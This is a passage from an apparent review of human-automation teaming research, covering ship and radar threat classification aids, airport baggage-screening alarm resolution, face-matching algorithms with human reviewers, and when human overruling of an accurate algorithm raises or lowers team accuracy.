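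Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six ships left people with too little attention to use the explanation. The explanation may also have repeated what they could already see, since participants who picked the right ship named its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the text. The count of matching moves could have been more useful, as 13 out of 15 is much stronger evidence than 8 out of 15, but people would have had to work out what counted as a low score.

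Participants did worse in the last two trials, without the aid, than in their first eight. Sixteen trials with help had apparently not improved their ability to spot hostile ships unaided. Two trials per person is weak evidence of lost skill, but a crew whose software fails in action would also have to search without the help they were used to.

### Explaining the rules, or stating the confidence

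In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested two other kinds of transparency in a simulator where students steered a ship to avoid a collision. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students were choosing an action rather than classifying something, but they also had to decide when to trust the aid.

In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade based its recommendations on the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the rules of the road, which usually favour a right turn. Its turn recommendations were correct 87.5 per cent of the time. When it correctly recommended a left turn, against the usual rule, students complied 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier experiment from the same research programme.

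Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but the algorithm had also changed. The earlier version of Caskade did not account for the rules, and different students used it. A group that used the new version without the explanation would have separated the two effects.

The second experiment did have a proper comparison group, as only half of the 56 students saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. Caskade was deliberately less reliable this time, with 75 per cent of its turn recommendations correct, and it made more mistakes on harder problems. The ratings had no significant effect on compliance, safety or trust. Students followed wrong recommendations 61 per cent of the time with the ratings and 51 per cent without them, but this difference could again be due to chance.

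Neither experiment included students steering without Caskade, so the results can't show how much it helped. The safety scores are also puzzling. In the second experiment, students who followed a supposedly wrong recommendation ended up with more than twice as much distance between the ships as students who rejected it. Pharmer and colleagues don't explain this, so the compliance results are easier to interpret than the safety scores.

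Students in both groups adjusted their compliance to the difficulty of the problem:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown to half the students | Recommendations that were wrong | Compliance, all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 27% | 73.4% |
| High | 65–69% | 41% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard. They suggest that students instead noticed the aid's mistakes on hard problems and lost trust in it.

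The table also suggests why the ratings made no difference. Caskade was right on all of the easy problems and 59 per cent of the hard ones, a gap of 41 points, but the ratings spanned 15 points at most. A student who saw "68%" and then "76%" had little reason to treat the two recommendations differently. Ratings that matched the real error rates would have been a fairer test, though the people who judged coloured dots for Bartlett and McCarley were shown an informative number and seem to have ignored it.

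## Airport baggage screening: who resolves the alarm

At an airport checkpoint, a screener looks at X-ray images of cabin bags and has a few seconds to decide whether each bag may go through. An explosives detection system draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. The airport can handle flagged bags in two ways. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the screener inspects the framed area and either clears the bag or sends it to a secondary search, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Under automatic decision, every flagged bag goes to the secondary search, and the screener cannot clear it.

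Under on-screen resolution, the screener is in the loop for every bag. Under automatic decision, she is out of the loop for flagged bags but still inspects the others and can send any of them to be searched. A bag is therefore searched if either the machine flags it or the screener finds it suspicious, which is the either-suffices rule from the radar example. The machine's authority is limited to requiring that somebody look inside the bag. Hold baggage is often screened under the opposite arrangement. *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger, 2019) describes how screeners there see only the images that the machine has flagged, which is in effect the both-required rule.

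Most countries that use these detectors for cabin bags treat the machine's result as final, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security. Some countries let screeners clear alarms because false alarms are so common, occurring on 6 to 20 per cent of bags.

### The price of clearing an alarm

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 125 contain a simulated explosive planted as a test. The detector flags 100 of the 125 and a tenth of the other bags, or about 988 false alarms. Under automatic decision, staff search all 1,088 flagged bags.

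Now suppose a skilled screener resolves the alarms. She clears 90 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly clears 15 of the 100 true ones. Staff search 184 flagged bags instead of 1,088, and 889 harmless bags avoid a search. But 15 bags with explosives also avoid it, one for about every 59 harmless bags.

Real bombs are much rarer than test items. If one bag in ten million held a bomb, the same screener would clear about 7.5 million harmless bags that had set off an alarm for each bomb she let through. Letting screeners clear alarms is therefore not obviously careless, if they really do recognise 85 per cent of true alarms.

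### What screeners do with true alarms

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared automatic decision, on-screen resolution and screening without a detector. Their participants were working screeners at two international airports. Automatic decision gave the best detection. It also produced slightly more false alarms, which the researchers considered acceptable in practice.

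The detector helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, which lack a complete bomb's battery, trigger, detonator and wires and can look like harmless organic material. These screeners were already good at finding complete bombs. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially on both. The two airports' screeners also differed in how familiar they were with such aids, so experience may not fully explain the difference in benefit.

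In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) looked more closely at on-screen resolution. They gave each of 122 screeners one of three simulated detectors. The first resembled machines then in use, the second had a stricter threshold, and the third worked like the first but was switched on for only a quarter of bags.

| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners upheld |
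|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like machines in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners found 79 to 88 per cent of complete bombs, even with the detector that flagged only 21 per cent of them. They did much worse with bare explosives. Using the detector with an 86 per cent hit rate, they dismissed about half of its true alarms on these, so the team detected fewer bare explosives than the detector alone. But they also cleared most of its false alarms, and sent about as many harmless bags to be searched as screeners whose detector had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

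Bombs inside electronic devices are also hard to recognise, because the device hides the wires and other parts. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested whether passengers could safely leave laptops and other devices in their bags. They analysed results from 98 screeners in three groups. The first group inspected devices in separate trays without a detector, the second inspected them in trays with a simulated detector, and the third inspected them inside bags with the detector. In the main test, each screener judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb. The detector flagged 12 of these (a hit rate of 75 per cent) and 34 harmless images (a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent).

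The first three rows of this table are reported results. The other four are estimates calculated from them. The estimates for automatic decision assume that screeners would judge unflagged bags as they did in the experiment.

| | Device in a tray | Device in a bag |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
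| Bombs sent to search, screener resolves alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs sent to search, automatic decision | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images sent to search, screener resolves alarms | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless images sent to search, automatic decision | 18% | 13% |

When bags contained devices, screeners who could overrule the detector sent about half as many bombs to the search as the detector flagged by itself. Automatically searching every bag the detector flagged would have doubled the team's hit rate, but about nine more harmless bags in every hundred would have been searched. A lower response criterion does not explain all of the gain. The team's sensitivity (d′) would also have risen, from 1.4 or 1.5 to just under 2, because screeners were discarding information the detector had supplied.

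When devices were in trays, screeners using the detector still found more bombs than those without it. It is unknown whether the detector also helped with devices in bags, because no group inspected those unaided. For the same reason, it is hard to say why screeners missed 82 per cent of the unflagged bombs in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to excessive reliance on the detector when it raised no alarm, which would be an error of omission. But screeners recognised fewer than half of the bombs in bags even when a red frame marked them, so they might have missed most of the unflagged ones without any detector.

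### Why true alarms look false

Huegli and colleagues describe the dismissed alarms as a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms start to ignore true ones. In the 2020 experiment, the share of alarms that screeners upheld closely matched the share that were true, and CASRA's newsletter links this to the cry-wolf effect. The match alone is poor evidence of that effect, because a screener who made no errors would also produce it. The match can also hide errors. In the 2022 experiment, with devices in trays, screeners upheld about 25 per cent of alarms and 26 per cent were true, yet they dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms and upheld a similar number of false ones.

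Better evidence for the effect comes from 2020, when screeners dismissed true alarms most noticeably with the detector that raised the most false ones. But false alarms cannot fully explain the dismissals. In 2022, the detector raised the same numbers of true and false alarms for both groups that used it, and the groups differed only in how hard their images were to read. Screeners still dismissed more true alarms when the device was in a bag.

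Screeners may also dismiss doubtful alarms because they are trying to be right as often as possible, without weighing how bad each kind of error is. If 26 per cent of alarms are true and the image is unreadable, clearing the bag is right 74 per cent of the time. Sending it to be searched is the better choice only if missing a bomb is at least 2.8 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. Missing a bomb is far worse than that, but a screener who is asked only to answer "OK" or "NOT OK" has to weigh the two errors herself. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are true. Below that same threshold, clearing an unreadable bag is more likely to be correct than searching it.

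Telling screeners to send every flagged bag to be searched is meant to have the same result as automatic decision, because a screener who follows the instruction adds no judgment of her own to the alarm. The practical advantage of automatic decision is that it does not depend on the screener remembering the instruction and applying it without exception.

### Rare targets in the laboratory and at the airport

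Airports raise the base rate of threats by inserting stored pictures of weapons and bombs into images of real bags and by sending testers through with mock weapons. Even so, according to CASRA's newsletter, only 1 or 2 per cent of the images that screeners see contain an explosive, nearly all of them simulated. In the 2022 experiment, bombs appeared in 4.2 per cent of the images, and 26 per cent of the detector's alarms were true. At a base rate of 1 to 2 per cent, only about 8 to 14 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true.

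If screeners respond to the share of alarms that are true, they will dismiss a larger proportion of true alarms at a real checkpoint, where true alarms are rarer, than they did in the laboratory. An experiment can also make on-screen resolution look better just by including more bombs.

A more recent experiment had an apparently reassuring result. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the performance of 99 screeners who worked with a simulated detector and could overrule it. The detector flagged 75 per cent of the bombs, but the screeners found 90 to 93 per cent, depending on the group. Even if they upheld every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs that the detector missed. If they had been unable to overrule alarms, the detection rate could have risen by at most seven to ten percentage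 points.

This test was easier than the one in 2022 because the bombs were not built into electronic devices and 12 per cent of images contained a bomb, so 60 per cent of alarms were true. If only 1 to 2 per cent of images had contained one, 10 to 18 per cent of the same detector's alarms would have been true. Huegli and colleagues removed seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which probably raised the averages a little. Nobody worked without the detector, so the high scores may be due more to the screeners' training than to teamwork.

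The experiment mainly studied a different kind of mistake, in which the detector frames a harmless object in a bag that has a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners' detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower when the detector made this mistake than when all its false alarms fell on harmless bags. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame, as the people looking for letters seemed to do.

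That explanation doesn't fully account for the results. In one group, half of the knife images had a misplaced frame. In another, a quarter did, and the other wrong frames were on harmless bags. If misplaced frames reduced detection only in the images where they appeared, the second group should have missed about half as many knives because of them, but its detection was no better. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the first group learned to treat even a wrong frame as a sign of a threat. Every flagged bag in that group did contain a weapon or a bomb, which could not be guaranteed at a real checkpoint.

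Automatic decision would send a bag with a misplaced frame to the search, where staff might find the knife by luck. Partly for this reason, Huegli and colleagues again recommend automatic decision or an equivalent instruction, although neither this experiment nor the one in 2022 tested it. Of these experiments, only the one from 2018 tested it directly. Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of all four experiments with professional screeners, so a replication by an unconnected group would be especially valuable.

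### How efficiently people use the machine's evidence

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley measured how much of an automated aid's help people waste, separately from any airport's rules. People searched coloured X-ray images for a knife, with and without an aid that stated in text whether a knife was present and was right 93 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared aided performance with several statistical models of how two judgements might combine, as in the coloured-dot experiments.

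People's performance most closely matched the coin-toss model, the least efficient one, in which a person follows the aid's diagnosis with a probability of 50 per cent. People had done somewhat better than that in the dot task. Searching a cluttered bag may leave less attention for weighing advice, and a text message doesn't show where the knife is, as a red frame does.

The model describes how well people performed, but not necessarily how they thought. The professional screeners in 2022 clearly did not choose at random, as they upheld 58 per cent of true alarms and 13 per cent of false ones when devices were in trays. Boskemper and colleagues also varied when the aid gave its judgement and how common knives were, but performance was similar across their three experiments. Rare targets are therefore unlikely to be the only reason people make poor use of these aids.

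A small recent experiment suggests that human screeners may add less as detectors improve. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 graduate students screen simulated subway baggage, with a forbidden item in 30 per cent of images. When the machine showed only "Danger" or "Safe", the team's d′ exceeded the machine's by about 70 per cent with a machine that was right 70 per cent of the time, 41 per cent with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent with one that was right 90 per cent of the time. When the most reliable machine also showed two intermediate warnings to indicate doubt, the students did worse than the machine alone, with a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56.

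Each level of reliability had only six students, so the exact percentages mean little. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the machine, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But someone who overruled good advice too often would also score below the machine, so the exclusion could make the teams look more accurate than they were. The shrinking advantage is still plausible, because a more accurate machine leaves a person fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule.

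### Better detectors and the search itself

Newer detectors use computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the bag. Huegli and colleagues cite hit rates of 80 per cent or more and false-alarm rates of 5 per cent or less. At those limits, and with explosives in 1 to 2 per cent of images, 14 to 25 per cent of alarms would be true. Even with explosives in 2 per cent of images, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 per cent for half of the alarms to be true. Screeners who are allowed to clear alarms will therefore still see mostly false ones.

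The bigger benefit may be that automatic decision becomes feasible. Searching 20 per cent of bags is impractical, but computer simulations cited in CASRA's newsletter indicate that airports could search 5 per cent without extra staff. An airport that buys a better detector and still lets screeners clear its alarms would be avoiding searches that its existing staff could probably carry out.

Screeners would still need to inspect the bags that the machine passes, because the 2025 experiment shows that they can find many bombs that the machine misses, and explosives detectors are not designed to find guns or knives. Some newer systems do mark these weapons, but screeners might then look less carefully for unmarked ones. CASRA (2025) tested this in an experiment that tracked where screeners looked.

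The experiments by Huegli and colleagues used simulated alarms, with experts placing the red frames by hand. Real detectors may make mistakes on different objects, perhaps ones that also confuse people. The experiments also counted a threat as detected once the screener marked it or rejected the image, without following the bag to the search table. The officer there can open the bag and test it for traces of explosives, which gives her much better evidence than an X-ray image. But under automatic decision she too would see mostly harmless bags, and a hurried search could miss some of the bombs that the rule was meant to catch. Airports could check this with the mock explosives they already send through, by recording how many reach the search table and how many the officers find there.

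## Face matching: a human with the final word over a better algorithm

A passport officer can overrule a face-matching algorithm that is correct, just as an airport screener can clear a true alarm. One-to-one face matching means deciding whether two images show the same person, or whether a photograph shows the person presenting it. Most people are poor at this with strangers, though they readily recognise their friends. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put typical error rates at 10 to 20 per cent with good photographs and above 30 per cent with images more like those in real use. They cite a test in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, with individual officers' scores ranging from 57 to 95 per cent.

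A face recognition algorithm turns each of two face images into a list of a few hundred numbers, measures how similar the lists are, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more genuine travellers. On good images, the best algorithms now outperform nearly everyone.

Airports use such algorithms in electronic passport gates, which compare a traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) write in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that gates in Britain and the EU require a human operator to validate correct decisions and overrule wrong ones. Officers also deal with travellers the gate rejects or cannot process. The usual reason for this oversight is that even a very accurate algorithm sometimes makes mistakes that a person would find obvious. The arrangement depends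 on the operator spotting those mistakes and leaving the correct decisions alone.

### Five experiments with a simulated system

Carragher and Hancock tested that assumption with British adults recruited online, between 38 and 53 in each group. Each person first judged 84 pairs of faces without help, half of them matching, and then another 84 with a line under the question such as "Computer says: same". The person always made the final decision. A control group saw the word "offline" instead, and its accuracy hardly changed, so practice does not explain the gains in the other groups.

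The labels came from a real algorithm, but it had classified every pair correctly, so Carragher and Hancock had to plant errors. In most of the experiments, they planted them in the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold, where it had come nearest to being wrong.

| Experiment | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: label only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
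| 1b: label and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a: people know the system's accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 2b: people do not know it | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 3: system errs on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 3: system errs on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group in the table used a system that was at least 90.5 per cent accurate. With its help, each group improved by 6 to 11 points but still did worse than the system alone, a result called augmentation without synergy.

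In experiment 1a, the system was wrong on 2 of 84 pairs, and the average participant was wrong on nearly 14. Even if participants accepted both of the system's errors, they must have overturned about 12 correct decisions on average, despite knowing that the system was right 97.6 per cent of the time. They also followed some of its mistakes. On wrongly labelled pairs, they were less accurate than people working alone, by 5 percentage points for matches and 15 for mismatches, though only four pairs in the whole test were wrongly labelled.

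In Experiment 3, one group had the best chance of beating the system because its system made errors only on pairs that about 90% or more of people get right on their own. Carragher and Hancock expected this group to correct those errors, accept the system's other answers and outperform it. The group did not outperform the system, and accuracy on the easy pairs dropped when the system's label was wrong.

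Adding a similarity score made no significant difference, and neither did numerical confidence in the coloured-dot task. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher, Hancock and McCarley, 2024) found that people's use of the labels most closely matched the least efficient models of how two judgements might combine.

People and algorithms tend to struggle with the same faces, which is part of the difficulty. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between human accuracy and the algorithm's similarity score on matching pairs, and a weaker correlation of −0.27 on mismatched pairs. The pairs an algorithm gets wrong are therefore likely to be harder than average for the person checking them.

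### Who gains from trusting the system

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked whether people who trust a face-matching system use it better. In their online study, 160 American adults judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a simulated system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Participants learned this figure in advance and saw three examples, including one mistake. Their accuracy averaged 82.2 per cent alone and 91.3 per cent with the system, again below the system's own 95 per cent.

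Before using the system, participants answered questions about it and about themselves. In every row of the table except the last, Carragher and colleagues measured improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement, so someone who made ten errors alone and five with help scored 50 per cent.

| Answer before using the system | Relation to improvement |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system minus confidence in oneself | Correlation of 0.32 |
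| Estimated accuracy of the system minus one's own | Correlation of 0.27 |
| Trust in the system | Correlation of 0.18 |
| Confidence in oneself | Correlation of −0.17 |
| Thinks the system is better at the task | Median 60%, against 22% for those who disagreed |
| Would prefer the system to a human partner | Median 58%, against 40% |
| Trusts the system to help | Median gain of 10 percentage points, against 6.25 |

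The correlations are modest, and because trust was not randomly assigned, other differences between people may explain them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people's confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to their accuracy when working alone (a correlation of 0.09). Self-confident people therefore had no better reason than anyone else to reject the system's answers.

People who trusted the system did worse when its labels were wrong. Each participant saw two pairs with wrong labels. The 130 people who said they trusted the system answered an average of 1.06 of these pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for the 30 who did not trust it. Without labels, the two groups had done equally well on such pairs. Those who trusted the system accepted more of its decisions, including more of the wrong ones, but did better overall because wrong decisions were rare.

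Participants seem to have foreseen some of this. They had just read that the system was right 95 per cent of the time, and on average they predicted that they would score 81.5 per cent with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to outscore the system.

### When overruling pays

Suppose an algorithm gets 95 of 100 cases right and a reviewer can overrule it. If each case has only two possible answers, every time she overrules the algorithm she either corrects one of its 5 errors or changes a right answer to a wrong one. The team is more accurate than the algorithm only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

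If an algorithm gets 95 of 100 cases right, a cautious reviewer who corrects two of its errors and overturns one right answer would raise the team's score to 96. A more active reviewer who corrects four of the five errors but overturns nine right answers would lower it to 90. A manager who counted only corrected errors would rate the second reviewer higher, even though his team was less accurate.

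More generally, let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Then

team accuracy = a(1 − s) + k(1 − a)

and the reviewer helps only if k(1 − a) is greater than s × a. With an algorithm that is right 95 per cent of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99.9 per cent, she must be more than 999 times as likely. Put another way, more than half of her overrulings must be right, however accurate the algorithm is.

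A reviewer who judges every case afresh meets this standard only if she is more accurate than the algorithm. If she is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of case and ignores the algorithm's label, on average she will correct 4.5 of its 5 errors but overturn 9.5 of its 95 right answers, lowering the team's accuracy to her own 90 per cent.

In the trust experiment, participants corrected an average of about 1.1 of the system's 2 errors but overruled about 2.6 of its 38 right answers, so only three in ten of their overrulings were right. They overruled about one right answer in 15, and with the same number of corrections they would have had to overrule only about one in 34 to match the system's accuracy on its own.

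Some individuals did much better. Fifteen people corrected both of the system's errors and added none, and another 22 finished with a single mistake. Both groups had averaged about 86 per cent alone, compared with 79 per cent for those who ended up less accurate than the system. With only 40 pairs, luck must explain some of these results. Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best partners are people who are already good at matching faces and trust automation.

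### Unequal errors and rare impostors

The break-even rule treats all errors as equally serious, but at a border they are not. The active reviewer corrected four errors and changed nine right answers to wrong ones. If each correction stopped an impostor and each new error only delayed a traveller, the reviewer would be worth having as long as admitting an impostor was at least 2.25 times as bad as causing a delay.

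Impostors are also far rarer at real borders than in these experiments, where half the pairs were mismatches. Carragher and Hancock cite European requirements that gates wrongly accept fewer than 0.1 per cent of mismatches and wrongly reject fewer than 5 per cent of true matches. If a million people, 100 of them impostors, use gates that only just meet both limits, the gates will on average admit 0.1 impostors and reject about 50,000 genuine travellers. If the officers who examine the rejected travellers then mistakenly admit one impostor in ten, about ten will enter the country, 100 times as many as the gates admitted. The officers are still needed because the 50,000 genuine travellers would otherwise be stuck, but in this example letting them overrule the gates makes the border less secure.

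People also find impostors harder to catch when they are rare. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, Mueller (2024) found that an automated system can help people with rare mismatches, but its decisions may also mislead them.

A stricter threshold may leave the reviewer with false matches that are harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on the false matches of four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs of faces from one algorithm without seeing its decision, and nine of the pairs showed different people. The loosest threshold allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons of different people, and the strictest one tested allowed between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Volunteers caught some of the false matches,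 but fewer of those that had survived stricter thresholds.

Reviewers' success also varied between algorithms, which Edakoth and colleagues take as a sign that some algorithms suit human oversight better than others. If so, this could help buyers choose between equally accurate products. However, each algorithm supplied only three false matches at each level of strictness, so a few unusual faces could have produced the difference. The researchers also chose the pairs that each algorithm scored as most similar, so reviewers might catch a larger share of errors in an ordinary mix.

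### Adjusting a forecast

None of the face-matching experiments let people choose whether to use the system. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, studied both that choice and accuracy, using a different task. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national mathematics test. For each student, they saw a profile of nine facts, such as family background, favourite subject and career plans.

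Participants chose whether their estimates would come from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the chosen estimate became the final prediction, so they had no say in individual cases. The other 184 saw the estimate already filled in and could change it. Sele and Chugunova had selected human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so participants saw almost the same numbers whichever source they chose.

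People chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they could not make adjustments and 73 per cent of the time when they could. They were also more confident in their predictions when they could make adjustments, but the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. This increase is small, and it includes changes to the human estimates as well as the model's.

People were also slightly less likely to adjust the worst estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, than the better ones (60 per cent against 64), and they made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". A more charitable explanation is that participants had only the nine facts that the model used. If a student from an unpromising background did brilliantly, those facts led both the model and the participant to estimate too low. A passport officer sometimes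 has better information than the algorithm because she can ask the traveller a question.

An organisation might accept slightly worse predictions if its staff would otherwise refuse to use a good model. This experiment can't show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because the alternative to the model was an equally accurate human estimate.

### Reasons to keep the reviewer

A traveller wrongly accused of using someone else's passport needs an official who can hear the objection, change the decision and be held responsible for it, even where the algorithm is more accurate and no law requires human review.

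Human review may also protect against failures that testing missed, such as a faulty camera or a new kind of forged photograph. Carragher and Hancock's experiments offer some support for this. In experiments 2a and 2b, participants who worked with a system that was right only 54.8 per cent of the time scored 73.6 and 75.0 per cent, about the same as they did alone. Knowing how bad the system was made no difference. People could apparently tell a nearly useless system from a good one, even though they could not tell which of a good system's decisions were wrong.

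In experiment 2b, human review lowered accuracy by 11.7 points with the good system and raised it by 20.2 points with the bad one. If an airport's system switched between those two levels, it would have to be in the bad state more than a third of the time for such reviewers to raise accuracy overall. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of review, because reviewers would probably find it harder to notice a system that suddenly deteriorates after months of good work than one that was bad from the start. However, Carragher and Hancock did not test obvious mistakes, such as a match between a man and a woman of different ages, and reviewers might catch nearly all of those.

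Better reviewers would change the results. On a difficult test reported in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students scored 82 per cent. Forensic examiners, who are trained to compare faces feature by feature, scored 90 per cent, and seven "super-recognisers", who have exceptional natural ability, scored 97 per cent. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that both kinds of specialist had some insight into their own accuracy. This insight matters as much as skill, because a reviewer has to know when her judgement is better than the algorithm's. Even so, a reviewer who is right 97 per cent of the time would lower the accuracy of an algorithm that is right 99.9 per cent of the time if she judged every case afresh.

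Job experience is no substitute for this ability. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested passport officers on a harder task, finding a person among several candidates that software had picked from a database. The officers did about 60 such checks a day at work, yet they were no better than untrained students, who made errors more than half the time.

### Averaging two independent judgements

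Hiding the label until the reviewer has judged the faces can keep it from misleading her. The label can affect how the faces look to her as well as which answer she gives. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a suspect's face with three candidates in simulated police searches. They rated whichever candidate had a high machine confidence score as looking most like the suspect, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

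Under fusion, the person and the algorithm rate each pair separately and a formula combines the ratings. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) tested this using existing ratings from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, on 84 of the face pairs from the test that Carragher and Hancock used. The study put the algorithm's similarity scores on the same five-point scale as the human ratings and took the simple average of the two.

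Accuracy here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher "same person" rating than a randomly chosen mismatch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaging helped most when the person and the algorithm were about equally accurate, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened (a correlation of −0.90). The limit was a gap of 0.092, so an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947 could gain from a person who scored 0.855, but averaging with most people who scored lower reduced accuracy.

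Signal detection theory predicts such a limit. If two observers' errors are independent and their ratings equally spread out, a simple average beats the better observer whenever the weaker one's d′ is at least 41 per cent of the stronger one's. Converted to d′, Phillips and colleagues' limit is stricter, at about 65 per cent, as one would expect if people and algorithms find the same faces hard, which Carragher and Hancock observed. By the same rough conversion, Carragher and Hancock's average participant was at the limit for the 90.5 per cent system and below it for the two more accurate ones.

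Phillips and colleagues then averaged the ratings only when the gap was within the limit, and otherwise used the algorithm's answer. This gave an average AUC of 0.969, higher than using the algorithm alone or averaging everyone's ratings with it. They chose the best limit using the same people and faces they used to measure the gain, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. A second test showed the same general pattern. A formula that gave weaker partners less weight, instead of including or excluding them, might do better still.

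Fusion takes away the reviewer's final word. She remains in the loop because she must rate every pair before the system can decide, but she can't override the combined result when she disagrees with it. Carragher and Hancock, who also see promise in fusion, say that the operator would still need some way to flag an egregious error. If she used it as freely as their participants overruled the system, she would lose much of the accuracy gained by averaging.

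## Radar threat classification: the AI refers the doubtful cases

Averaging a person's judgement with an algorithm's requires the person to judge every case, and an operator with thirty contacts on her radar screen may not have time. With referral, she judges only the few contacts that the AI passes to her, so the team's accuracy depends on which contacts it refers and how many.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) derives a rule for which contacts an AI should label itself and which it should refer to a human operator, and tests the rule on a simulated radar screen. The AI first estimates the probability that each contact in a batch is hostile. It then labels each contact or refers it. The operator analyses the referred contacts without seeing the AI's estimates, and her label is final. The rule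 assumes that she becomes less accurate as the AI sends her more contacts in the same amount of time.

### The referral index

The rule compares two expected costs for each contact. In the experiment, a false alarm cost 8, a miss cost 12 and a correct label cost nothing. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile. Calling it hostile is a mistake if it is harmless, so that label has an expected cost of 8(1 − p). Calling it harmless has an expected cost of 12p. The AI chooses the cheaper label, so its cost is

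A(p) = the smaller of 8(1 − p) and 12p

The AI labels a contact hostile only if the probability that it is hostile is above 40 per cent, because at 40 per cent the two labels have the same expected loss.

The operator's expected cost depends on her hit rate and false-alarm rate when she has w contacts to classify:

H(p, w) = 8(1 − p) × false-alarm rate(w) + 12p × [1 − hit rate(w)]

Kaza and colleagues also allow for a fixed charge per referral, which they set to zero in the experiment. The referral index is the difference between the two costs, or how much the team can expect to save by giving the contact to the operator:

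R(p, w) = A(p) − H(p, w)

Participants in the experiment classified contacts using a flow chart of questions about speed, altitude and so on. Following it correctly would give a hit rate of 87 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent.

| Chance that the contact is hostile | AI's expected cost | Operator's expected cost | Referral index | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.15 | AI |
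| 10% | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 | Operator |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 3.96 | Operator |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.44 | −0.64 | AI |

By this calculation, the operator should get every contact with a probability between about 3 and 83 per cent. But this assumes she has time to follow the flow chart for all of them.

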